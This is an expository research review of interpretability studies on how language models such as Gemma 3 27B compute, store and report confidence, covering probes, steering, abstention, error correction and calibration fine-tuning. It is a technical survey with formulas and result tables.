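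P(True) resembles stated confidence, except that researchers read it from a probability instead of the model's words. P(IK) is a correctness signal because it estimates whether the model gets the question right. The probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied at the end of a question estimate something similar. Neither P(True) nor P(IK) shows how the network arrives at a judgement, or whether the model would act on it without being asked.

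### Worked out on request or stored in advance

When a model reports that it is "almost certain" of an answer, it may have computed that confidence only after being prompted for it, by looking back at the question and answer and evaluating them. Alternatively, it may evaluate every answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result in a hidden state and retrieve it if a later prompt requires it. Dharshan Kumaran, Arthur Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare these accounts in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*.

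Gemma 3 27B received a prompt containing a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, followed by a line break. The instructions after the line break were to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the prompt ended with "Confidence:". The hidden state at the line break cannot reflect these instructions, because they come later in the text.

If the model stores its confidence in advance, steering at the line break should change the rating, and the effect should appear in earlier layers than at the final colon, because the model has to store the signal before it can fetch it. If the model instead works out its confidence on request, there should be no confidence signal at the line break to steer. Steering at the final colon should change the rating in either case, so success there would not distinguish the two accounts.

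The researchers built a steering vector from 50 correct answers, 25 that Gemma had rated with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. Adding the vector at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The effect peaked at layers 21–25 of 62 when they steered at the line break, and at layers 30–35 when they steered at the final colon. Steering one token after the line break or at the last token before the answer had no effect.

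The vectors in these interventions were only 6% or 15% as long as the hidden state, far shorter than the one Ferrando and colleagues used. The shorter vector kept the hidden states within their normal variation, and the longer one took them slightly outside it.

To test whether the line break carries the content of the answer rather than a judgement of it, the researchers copied its hidden state from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Both effects were larger than the effect of swapping states between questions with similar confidence. Since the two questions were unrelated, the copied state must have carried information about confidence that was not tied to one answer.

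In another test, they replaced the input representations of the answer's tokens with averages to remove the information about what the model had answered. The model's stated confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden states, one token and one layer at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, and restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected so close to the reply.

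A recovery of 24% means that other routes could account for much of the effect, and tests that blocked attention help to identify them. With a shorter prompt, stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Stopping the final colon from attending to the line break changed up to 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30–36. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, but in the earlier layers 22–28. This order fits a signal that passes from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon.

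With the original, longer prompt, stopping the final colon from attending to the line break had no effect, probably because the signal also travelled through the instructions in between. Stopping all later tokens from attending to the answer's last token changed 50% of ratings. Letting only the line break attend to that token reduced this to 20%, so the line break can pass on much of the information, but not all of it.

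The results are good evidence that Gemma stores a confidence signal before anyone asks for a rating. They do not rule out further evaluation afterwards, since Gemma could also assess the answer while processing the instructions and pass the result to the final colon. The researchers call storage the dominant route, not the only one. Their claim that the evaluation is automatic is weaker, because the prompt began by telling Gemma that it would see an answer it had given before. That could have triggered an evaluation even though the request for a rating came later.

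### More than token probabilities, but not more accurate

The stored signal could still be a simple summary of how probable the answer's tokens were when the model wrote them. The researchers tested this by predicting stated confidence in three ways: from token probabilities, from the hidden state at the line break, and from both together. The share of the variance that only the hidden state explains is

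R²(hidden state alone) = R²(both) − R²(token probabilities).

Six summaries of the token probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the first token's probability, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The hidden state explained a further 38%.

Stated confidence therefore draws on more than how fluently the model produced the answer. However, the 38% comes from layer 40, well after the layers where steering at the line break worked best, so some of that information may never reach the rating. Probes could also read confidence from tokens where steering had no effect.

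Despite the extra information, stated confidence was worse than the average token probability at separating Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* describes the stored signal as a richer evaluation of the answer, meaning that it contains different information, not that it is more often right.

### Deciding whether to answer

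A confidence signal matters more if the model also uses it when nobody asks for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues studied this in their abstention experiment with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

Each model first answered 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. This gave two measures of its confidence. *Calibrated confidence* is the probability of the chosen option after an adjustment to the model's output scores. If zᵢ is the score of option i, its adjusted probability is

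pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/τ),

where τ is a constant chosen on separate questions to make confidence match accuracy as closely as possible. A τ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and GPT-4o needed 4.1. For stated confidence, the model saw its answer again and chose one of the same ten classes as before.

The researchers then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 64% to 69%.

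Calibrated confidence from the first round predicted these choices better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily related material could be found on Wikipedia. An increase of 10 percentage points in GPT-4o's confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, and Gemma when its confidence was about 38%. Models with similar information about their own reliability can therefore behave very differently. But confidence was still a weak predictor. On its own it gave a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

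Steering tested whether confidence causally affects abstention. On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained 28% of the time without steering. Averaged over layers 30–40, the rate was 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The steering vector was at most 6% as long as the hidden state. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59% at the low-confidence extreme to 54% at the high-confidence extreme, as expected if Gemma was now attempting questions it had been right to avoid.

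Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the four answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns probabilities into a choice. The 67% is less informative than it looks because the model picks the option with the highest probability, so making abstention less probable is almost the same as making the model abstain less often. The steering vector also came from differences in how strongly Gemma preferred answering to abstaining, so the experiment is better evidence that steering controls abstention than that confidence plays a role.

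The link to confidence is firmer because the first-round measures, taken before abstaining was possible, predicted what the models did later. A final experiment strengthened it by telling each model to answer only if it was more than T% confident, with T ranging from 0 to 100. Both T and first-round confidence affected abstention. For GPT-4o with calibrated confidence C, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

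T₅₀ = 1.80 × C − 97.6.

If a model followed the instruction exactly, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain (T₅₀) would equal its confidence (C). At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o's T₅₀ was only 46%, so it often abstained when the instruction told it to answer. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that made it abstain reliably. Models can apply a confidence rule, but how they do so depends on the model and the prompt.

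### No extra access to correctness

Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether these answers were right. Its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for calibrated confidence. Yet in all four models, each measure helped predict whether the model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the other measure.

To look for a common source of Gemma's stated and calibrated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues trained probes to predict both from the model's hidden state at the last token before its answer, in the round without an abstention option. At layer 37, the probes explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence. When the prediction already used the hidden state, adding one confidence measure did not appreciably improve the prediction of the other. Both measures therefore appear to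 reflect part of the information in the hidden state, which contains more than either does.

The same hidden states were much less informative about correctness. A probe for telling right answers from wrong ones reached an AUROC of only 0.59. The model could still have had some additional information about its errors that its confidence didn't reflect, and used it when deciding whether to abstain.

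The researchers tested this with the part of the correctness probe's score that the two confidence measures did not account for. If Gemma had privileged access to correctness, this residual should have predicted which questions it would decline. The residual's AUROC was 0.51, no better than guessing. In this test, Gemma's abstention appeared to follow its confidence, even when that confidence was wrong.

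The test was not very sensitive. The probe scored only 0.59, so it captured little information about correctness and left little residual that could predict anything. Even calibrated confidence only weakly separated Gemma's right and wrong answers on these questions. A better probe, or one applied after the answer, might have found a residual with predictive value.

The two confidence measures also don't fully explain abstention. When the researchers used the whole hidden state instead of the correctness probe's score, a signal in it still predicted abstention after they controlled for both measures, with an AUROC of 0.77. The AUROC was 0.75 when they also controlled for the probabilities of all four options. They do not know what this signal represents. It could be another part of the model's confidence, or something about the options, such as whether any of them looks plausible. Information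 about the options would be useful because the prompt had warned that there might be no right answer.

### Catching and correcting errors

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the signal at the line break also helps a model find its mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions without any written reasoning and rated its confidence. It then saw each question and answer again, judged the answer correct or incorrect with a "Y" or "N", and gave a second answer.

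Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It always chose the most likely token, so the improvement did not come from random variation in sampling.

The researchers trained probes on the hidden state at the line break after the answer, before the request for a verdict. They compared the probes with combinations of behavioural measures: token probabilities, stated confidence and, for predicting what happened after the verdict, the logit margin between "Y" and "N". For verdicts on all answers, the comparison also included whether the answer was right. The AUROCs were as follows.

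| Outcome to predict | Answers | Behavioural measures | Probe at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's verdict, all answers | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Gemma's verdict, wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether Gemma changed a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the changed answer was right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The internal signal adds to the behavioural measures by widely varying amounts, and it adds most when predicting which errors Gemma will flag. Token probabilities were nearly useless for this, presumably because the model can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. A classifier based on the words and lengths of the questions and answers reached only 0.564 for verdicts, so the probe was not relying on wording alone.

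The probe's score reflects Gemma's internal confidence more than the correctness of its answers. The score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict, 0.60 with Gemma's stated confidence and 0.46 with whether the answer was right. This is partly because the researchers trained the probe on verdicts. Even so, the pattern means that the 0.986 shows how early Gemma's judgement is available, not how good it is.

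The last row of the table is more relevant to hidden knowledge. About a third of Gemma's revisions of wrong answers succeeded. No behavioural measure predicted which ones, but the probe did slightly, scoring 0.614. Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar gap, with 0.68 for the probe and 0.58 for the behavioural measures. The hidden state seems to contain some information about whether the model can find a better answer, though Gemma's probe score is too low to be of much practical use.

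The probe did much better when the wrong answers came from GPT-4o instead of Gemma. It predicted successful corrections with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, against 0.64 to 0.71 for the behavioural measures. But Gemma had already answered most of these questions correctly, and 83–89% of its corrections succeeded. The probe may partly have detected which answers Gemma knew, which is easier than predicting whether Gemma can recover from its own mistake.

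To separate these possibilities for Gemma's own answers, Kumaran and colleagues estimated P(IK) as the share of 20 sampled answers that were right. Adding the line-break probe to P(IK) improved predictions of whether the second answer was correct, though only from 0.915 to 0.934. A probe for P(IK) and the probe for verdicts used almost perpendicular directions (cosine 0.007). This fits the difference between knowing how to answer a question and judging a particular answer, but it isn't strong evidence by itself because nearly perpendicular directions are common in a space with thousands of dimensions.

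The line break also had a causal role. The researchers measured error detection with

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of right answers that Gemma approved, F is the share of wrong answers that it approved, and z converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means that Gemma approves both kinds equally often. On a sample of 1,000 questions, d′ was 1.17. It fell to 0.09 when the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, and returned to 0.89 when they restored the line break at layer 30. That is about 74% of the loss. Restoring the next token did nothing, even though probes could read the verdict there too.

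Replacing only the line break's hidden state with an average had no effect on error detection. Replacing only the hidden state of the answer's last token was highly disruptive in the earlier layers. At layer 27, replacing both did more damage than replacing the last token's alone (d′ fell to 0.31 instead of 0.82). The two tokens apparently carry overlapping copies of the signal, so Gemma can detect errors without the line break's hidden state, even though that state is enough to restore most of its judgement.

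### Do the results fit together?

In both the rating and error-detection experiments, Gemma evaluates an answer around the time it is complete, and the hidden state just after the answer can influence what the model later reports. Unlike the rating prompt, the error-detection prompt did not begin with a notice that an earlier answer would follow, so that notice is less likely to have caused the evaluation in the rating experiment. Yang and Jia's results are consistent with these findings, since steering at the answer's last token controlled whether models retracted the answer.

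These findings are harder to connect to abstention. Steering just before the answer did not affect the later rating in the trivia experiment, but it had a large effect on abstention in the abstention experiment. The question format probably explains the difference. By that point in a multiple-choice question, Gemma has already read every candidate answer and can compare them, whereas an open question gives it no answer to evaluate yet. This explanation would be more secure if the same vector changed both abstention before an answer and stated confidence after one, but neither Kumaran and colleagues nor *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* describes testing this.

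The abstention experiment found no evidence that the model uses correctness, beyond its confidence, when deciding whether to answer. The error-detection experiment probed the model after it had answered and found information about future corrections that the behavioural measures missed. These findings are compatible, because a model could hold a weak signal about whether it can fix an error without using that signal to decide whether to abstain. These tests do not settle whether correctness and confidence lie along different directions.

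In all three sets of results, the confidence a model reports contains information that its token probabilities lack, but does not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. On first answers in the error-detection experiment, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and token probabilities had 0.76. Some of the extra information must therefore reflect influences other than accuracy. One may be how convincing an answer looks to the model. In a test on 1,929 questions, Gemma approved 59% of its own wrong answers, compared with 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o and 2% of unrelated ones.

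All three studies have the same lead author, and their interventions rely mainly on Gemma 3 27B and on short factual answers. The researchers repeated the rating experiment with Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. Restoring the activations at the line break again brought back some of the model's stated confidence, but replacing them with an average did no damage. Information about confidence had built up over the written reasoning and was about as easy to read at the end of it as at the line break. A model that reasons at length may not store its confidence in a single place.

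## Are correctness and confidence represented separately?

Gemma's decisions about whether to abstain followed its confidence even where that confidence was wrong. One explanation is that a network holds separate correctness and confidence signals, and that its words and decisions depend mostly on the confidence signal. Miao and Ungar (2026) make the most direct case for this in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They argue that models state poor confidence scores because they fail to read out the good estimate they hold internally.

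### Two probes at right angles

Miao and Ungar studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on maths, general knowledge, trivia and questions that invite misconceptions. They used three prompts:

- The *pure correctness* prompt asks the model to solve a problem and doesn't mention confidence.
- The *pure confidence* prompt asks it to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it is that it could solve the problem, without solving it.
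- The *joint* prompt asks it to rate its confidence and then solve the problem.

They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, and trained two probes by ridge regression. This method predicts a number y from a hidden state h, choosing the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. The accuracy probe used hidden states from the pure correctness prompt, and its target was *empirical accuracy*, the share of 50 sampled answers to a question that were right. The confidence probe used hidden states from the pure confidence prompt, and its target was the number the model stated. Both targets concern whether the model can answer a question, like P(IK), and not whether one particular answer is right.

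In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on test questions, and the confidence probe up to 85%. The cosine between the two probes' weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the vectors were almost perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model probably represents its likelihood of being right and its stated confidence in separate subspaces.

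To compare the two prompts, Miao and Ungar computed a confidence direction by subtracting the mean hidden state for low-confidence cases from the mean for high-confidence cases, and computed an accuracy direction in the same way. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26, at layer 21, with the pure confidence prompt, but with the joint prompt it was negative throughout the network, reaching −0.63 at layer 15. They call this *reasoning contamination* and suggest that the model treats the effort of solving a hard problem as a reason for confidence.

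The measurement doesn't fit that explanation well. Under the joint prompt, the model is asked for its rating before the solution, and the hidden state comes from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The change must come from the instructions, though it could also reflect which questions end up in each group. If Qwen states higher confidence on long problems under the joint prompt, and gets long problems wrong, length alone will make the two averages differ in opposite ways.

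### Setting the stated number

To show that the confidence direction affects behaviour, Miao and Ungar asked each question with eleven versions of the pure confidence prompt. One told the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, and another told it to trust its reasoning. For each question q, they averaged the hidden states from the versions that produced a rating above 75 and subtracted the average for those that produced a rating below 25. The steering vector v is the mean of these differences over all questions. While the model wrote its rating, they changed each hidden state h to

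h + α n v/‖v‖,

where n is the average length of a hidden state at that layer and α is the strength. An α of 0.75 therefore adds a vector three quarters as long as a typical hidden state. The average stated confidence, in per cent, changed as follows.

| Model | Questions | α = −0.75 | No steering | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trivia | 17.8 | 48.1 | 87.7 |
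| Mistral-7B | Maths | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Trivia | 34.5 | 56.2 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trivia | 45.5 | 60.6 | 67.8 |

A vector built only from maths problems also worked on trivia. Over the same range of strengths, it moved Llama's average from 6% to 77%, but Qwen's only from 53% to 64%. Vectors from the base models also worked in the chat versions.

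The direction clearly controls the stated number, so it counts as internal confidence as defined here. What the direction represents is less clear. Comparing versions of the same question removes differences in difficulty and topic, but the high and low ratings came from different instructions. The direction may therefore represent an instruction to sound sure or unsure rather than the model's assessment of the problem.

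Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence. For each question, the probe estimated the model's accuracy from the hidden state, and a curve fitted on separate questions converted this estimate into a target confidence. They had already measured the average stated confidence at each steering strength from −2 to +2. They used these measurements to find the strength that should produce the target, and steered the model by that amount while it rated its confidence.

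On maths, the expected calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, though the reductions range from 3.4-fold to nearly 11-fold. The correction shows that the accuracy probe is informative and that steering can make a model state a chosen number. It would work just as well with an accuracy estimate from outside the model, so it isn't evidence about how the model stores either signal.

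### What a right angle shows

The case for separate signals rests mainly on the cosine between the two probes, which is less than 0.04. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, so two random directions have a typical cosine of 1/√3584, or about 0.017. The largest of 28 such cosines, one for each layer, would be about 0.04. The two probes are thus about as close to perpendicular as random directions would be.

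But perpendicular weight vectors can give strongly correlated readings. Suppose a hidden state has just two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, which each have variance 1 across questions and correlate at 0.8. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads x₁, and a probe with weights (0, 1) reads x₂. Their weight vectors are perpendicular, but each reading predicts 64% of the variance in the other. Conversely, a probe with weights (−0.8, 1) reads x₂ − 0.8x₁, which has no correlation with x₁, although the cosine between its weights and (1, 0) is −0.62. A strongly negative cosine, like the one for the joint prompt, therefore doesn't show that two readings are negatively correlated.

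The correlation between the readings of two probes with weights w₁ and w₂ is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use this quantity as a corrected cosine. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect different kinds of truth and falsehood, then tested each probe on the other kinds. The corrected cosine between two probes predicted almost perfectly how well one would work on the other's data (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine did much worse (0.56). The hidden states had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100 of them. Two probes can differ in thousands of directions along which the data hardly vary, which lowers their cosine without much effect on their readings.

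Ying and colleagues also found that probes for ordinary truths worked poorly on *sycophantic* lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a probe trained on all kinds of data together worked well on all of them. Separately trained probes can therefore fail to transfer even when the hidden states contain a single direction that works for both.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, identify a further problem. They distinguish the vector that a network adds to a hidden state when a feature is present from the vector that reads the feature out. If features 1 and 2 have strengths z₁ and z₂ and the network adds them along a₁ and a₂, a probe b₁ for feature 1 gives

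b₁·h = z₁(b₁·a₁) + z₂(b₁·a₂).

To read feature 1 cleanly, the probe b₁ has to be perpendicular to a₂, the direction that stores feature 2, but not to the probe for feature 2. Garg and colleagues prove that a network can store a feature along one direction while a probe reads it along another that is almost perpendicular to the first. The angle between two probes is therefore a poor guide to the angle between the directions that store the features. Miao and Ungar's results may include an example, since the directions they made from averages were somewhat aligned at the same layer where the ridge weights were almost perpendicular.

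### One concept, several directions

Miao and Ungar's two main probes also came from different prompts, one asking the model to solve a problem and the other telling it not to. The prompts could account for some of the difference between the probes, even if the model used a single signal for both tasks.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how large such an effect can be, using whether a model registers that it is being tested as the concept instead of confidence. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs with the same task text throughout. For each pair, Noël computed the direction by subtracting the average hidden state for the "ordinary" version from the average for the "test" version.

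Across ten models, two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. With different wordings, the cosine fell to 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings. The wording also determined whether larger Qwen2.5 models appeared more or less aware of being tested than smaller ones.

We don't know whether confidence directions depend on wording to the same degree. If they do, two probes for a single signal may not have a cosine near 1. The cosine of 0.04 between accuracy and confidence needs a baseline, such as the cosine between two accuracy probes trained on differently worded prompts. If that were also close to zero, we couldn't use the 0.04 to judge whether accuracy and confidence are separate.

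### Stronger tests

A better test would train both probes on the same hidden states, from the same prompt and token, and then check how well each probe predicts the other's target. It would also steer the model along one probe's direction and check whether the other probe's reading changes. Researchers have tried each of these in part.

Miao and Ungar partly answer the objection about angles in their appendix. They found ten directions for each target instead of one, and applied them to a shared set of hidden states. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its R², and removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96%. They consider this their strongest evidence, but the two-coordinate example would pass the same test, because deleting x₂ has no effect on a probe that reads only x₁, however closely the two are correlated.

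Another of their tests is more convincing. They predicted each target using only the directions found for the other, and these predictions explained at most 5.6% of the target's variance. In the two-coordinate example, the figure would have been 64%. The highest correlation between any combination of accuracy readings and any combination of confidence readings was 0.40, and lower in most layers. So the two sets of readings overlap only a little.

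This is evidence that the probes pick up different information, but it doesn't show that the model maintains two signals. These models' stated confidence has little to do with their accuracy, so good probes for the two targets will disagree. They would disagree even if a model formed a single estimate of its accuracy, and the topic, the tone of the prompt or a tendency to answer "90" then outweighed that estimate in the number it stated.

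Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had Gemma 4 31B answer 2,000 multiple-choice questions and rate its confidence, without any mention of abstaining. The model later saw each answer again and chose either to commit to it, in which case a user would supposedly see it, or to say "I don't know". Kumaran trained one probe to predict whether the answer was right and another to predict the later choice, both from the same hidden state immediately after the answer.

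At layer 38, the probe for whether Gemma would abstain had an AUROC of 0.94, while the correctness probe levelled off at about 0.66. The cosine between the two probes was −0.01. The abstention probe's readings formed two clusters, and the smaller one contained 15.7% of the questions, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma later abstained. The model had apparently sorted its answers by whether it would abstain before anyone mentioned that option.

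The difference in AUROC is unsurprising in itself, because the choice is something the model will do, and its hidden states should predict that better than they predict a fact about the world. The cosine is open to the same objection as Miao and Ungar's. Kumaran's analysis of behaviour is more informative because it tests the alternative that stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness and the model abstains whenever the estimate is too low. Under this account too, stated confidence would predict abstention better than it predicts correctness.

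To rule out that stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, Kumaran removed from it everything that could be predicted from the calibrated probability of the chosen option, the best available measure of correctness. The remainder should then have been noise, but it predicted abstention in all eight combinations of four models and two question sets, with a median AUROC of 0.64. It did not predict correctness (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from the option probability, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

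Stated confidence therefore seems to contain some information about correctness and some, unrelated to correctness, about how readily the model commits to an answer. This supports a partial separation between correctness and confidence. The conclusion assumes that the option probability captures most of the information about correctness. Kumaran's results support that assumption, because adding stated confidence to the option probability barely improved predictions of which answers were right.

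Kumaran also built one steering vector from high and low stated confidence and another from high and low option probability. In Gemma 4, their cosine similarity was 0.35 to 0.48 over the layers that mattered most for abstention. After removing what the two vectors had in common, Kumaran could change how often Gemma abstained by steering with what remained of either one. In Gemma 3 27B, the cosine similarity reached about 0.80, too high to separate the vectors usefully, which fits the earlier evidence that one internal state underlies both measures in that model. The degree of separation may differ between models. The experiment could not show whether steering confidence affects correctness, because the answers were already fixed.

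*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to that test, and its results look less like a separation. It compares the confidence that Llama-3.1-8B states with the model's uncertainty over the answer options in a separate run. The directions for the two were aligned, and interventions changed the stated confidence while leaving accuracy mostly intact. Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the models that Miao and Ungar studied. Both sets of findings can be right, because a model's stated confidence could follow how strongly it favours one option, even when that option is wrong.

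Steering one property may also change another, even when steering the second barely changes the first. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that sometimes propose an answer during their reasoning and then backtrack to reconsider it. Steering along a direction built from stated confidence changed the probability of backtracking. Steering along a direction built from the probability of backtracking changed that probability more, but had little effect on stated confidence. Steering only along the confidence direction would have made the two directions seem interchangeable.

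### Three measures of confidence

If there were one underlying signal, different measures of confidence should at least rank questions similarly. Ghosh and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study, with hypotheses and criteria fixed in advance. They gave their five small Qwen2.5 models six sets of 500 questions each, three on facts and three on maths. For each question, they compared the model's stated confidence with a behavioural measure (the agreement among ten sampled answers) and an internal one (the reading of a probe on the hidden state before the answer).

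Across all models and question sets, stated confidence was nearly unrelated to both the internal measure (correlation 0.086) and the behavioural measure. The behavioural and internal measures agreed moderately in most of the 30 combinations of model and question set.

The internal and behavioural measures agree partly because the probe was trained to predict disagreement among the sampled answers, not whether an answer is correct. The study therefore shows that a model's stated confidence does not match how consistently it answers. This is a weaker finding than showing that stated confidence is separate from an internal estimate of correctness.

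Calibrating each measure separately for each model and question set raised the correlation between stated confidence and the internal measure to 0.83. This increase mostly reflects differences in difficulty between the question sets, rather than agreement on individual questions. If a model gets 80% of one set right and 10% of another, calibration will move both measures towards 0.8 on the first set and 0.1 on the second. The measures will then correlate strongly over the two sets combined, even if they disagree about every question within a set.

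Ghosh and colleagues had also predicted that the mismatches between the model's stated confidence and its behaviour would depend on features of the question. But they found no link between the size of the mismatch and the question's length, or whether it contained a year, other digits or several names.

### Training a model to state the probe's reading

If a model has a usable correctness signal that its words don't reflect, training might teach the model to express it. Cacioli (2026, *Making LLMs Say What They Know*) tried this on eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In seven of them, a linear probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88, while the models' average stated confidence was about 95–99%. Cacioli fine-tuned the model to state the probe's readings as its confidence, using *LoRA*, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original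 ones unchanged.

In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence then recovered 91–115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A figure above 100% means the fine-tuned model did better than the probe. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version of the training closed 66% of the gap, measured from the probabilities of the confidence tokens rather than the number the model wrote.

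Cacioli argues that the training repairs a route inside the network from the correctness signal to the token where the model states its confidence. The model's answers to 83% of questions didn't change, so most of what it learned concerned how it reports confidence. Copying hidden states at the confidence token transferred about 90% of the effect in either direction, while copying them in the middle of the question transferred none. The copying results are good evidence that the change takes effect where the model reports its confidence. They don't identify the components involved or show that an intact route existed before the training.

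Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, applied a similar method to two models that reason before answering, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Their probe reads the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer. They had each model answer trivia questions, replaced its stated confidence with the probe's reading, and fine-tuned the model's base version on the result. In one training example, Qwen named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow, and the probe lowered the figure to 66.

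The expected calibration error of Qwen's stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on new trivia questions, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on average over three other sets of factual questions. When Xi and colleagues left the original confidence scores in the training data, the error on those three sets barely improved (0.522). They also tried replacing each score with the share of sampled answers to the question that were right. These labels were more accurate than the probe's readings but produced a worse-calibrated model, with an error of 0.227. They attribute this to the probe's label depending only on information in the hidden state, which the model can learn to report, while the more accurate label also contains variation that the model can only memorise.

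Xi and colleagues made a comparison that Miao and Ungar did not. They simply rescaled Qwen's original confidence scores, using a curve fitted on trivia questions. On other trivia questions, this reduced the calibration error to 0.013, lower than the fine-tuned model's. The error was much higher on the other question sets (0.274), and rescaling could not make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Miao and Ungar reported calibration only on maths problems from the same collection they used to fit their method, so rescaling alone might have produced much of their improvement.

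Sometimes a model's stated confidence only needs to be rescaled. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the probe was much better calibrated than the forecasting model's stated confidence, but the two separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. In Xi and colleagues' Qwen model, by contrast, the hidden states held information that the stated confidence lacked, and fine-tuning raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.825 to 0.928 on trivia and from 0.715 to 0.783 on the other sets.

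Fine-tuning also passes the probe's mistakes on to the model. Xi and colleagues' probe was good at identifying questions the model could answer, but poor at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question (AUROC 0.65 for Qwen). Picking the answer with the highest probe score was hardly better than picking the most common one. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen sometimes chose the same wrong answer in all four orders of the options. These answers had an average probe score of 0.67, and the fine-tuned models remained confident in them too.

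## How much of what a model knows is missing from its outputs?

Xi and colleagues' fine-tuning worked because Qwen's hidden states held information that its stated confidence lacked. But a model's outputs also include the probability it gives to every possible next token, and people can ask it to judge an answer instead of producing one. Information missing from its reply may still be present in these probabilities, where people can find it without a probe.

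Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, gave an early account of why probes and answers disagree. They took the probabilities that two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, gave to proposed answers and compared them with a linear probe on the last layer. The probe was more accurate on all three question sets, by anything from less than 1 percentage point to more than 20. Some researchers had likened such gaps to lying. Liu and colleagues instead sorted the disagreements into three types:

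- *Confabulation*: the model is confident of a wrong answer, and the probe is unsure.
- *Heterogeneity*: the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.
- *"Deception"*: the model is confident of a wrong answer, and the probe is confident of the right one. The name is not meant to imply any intention.

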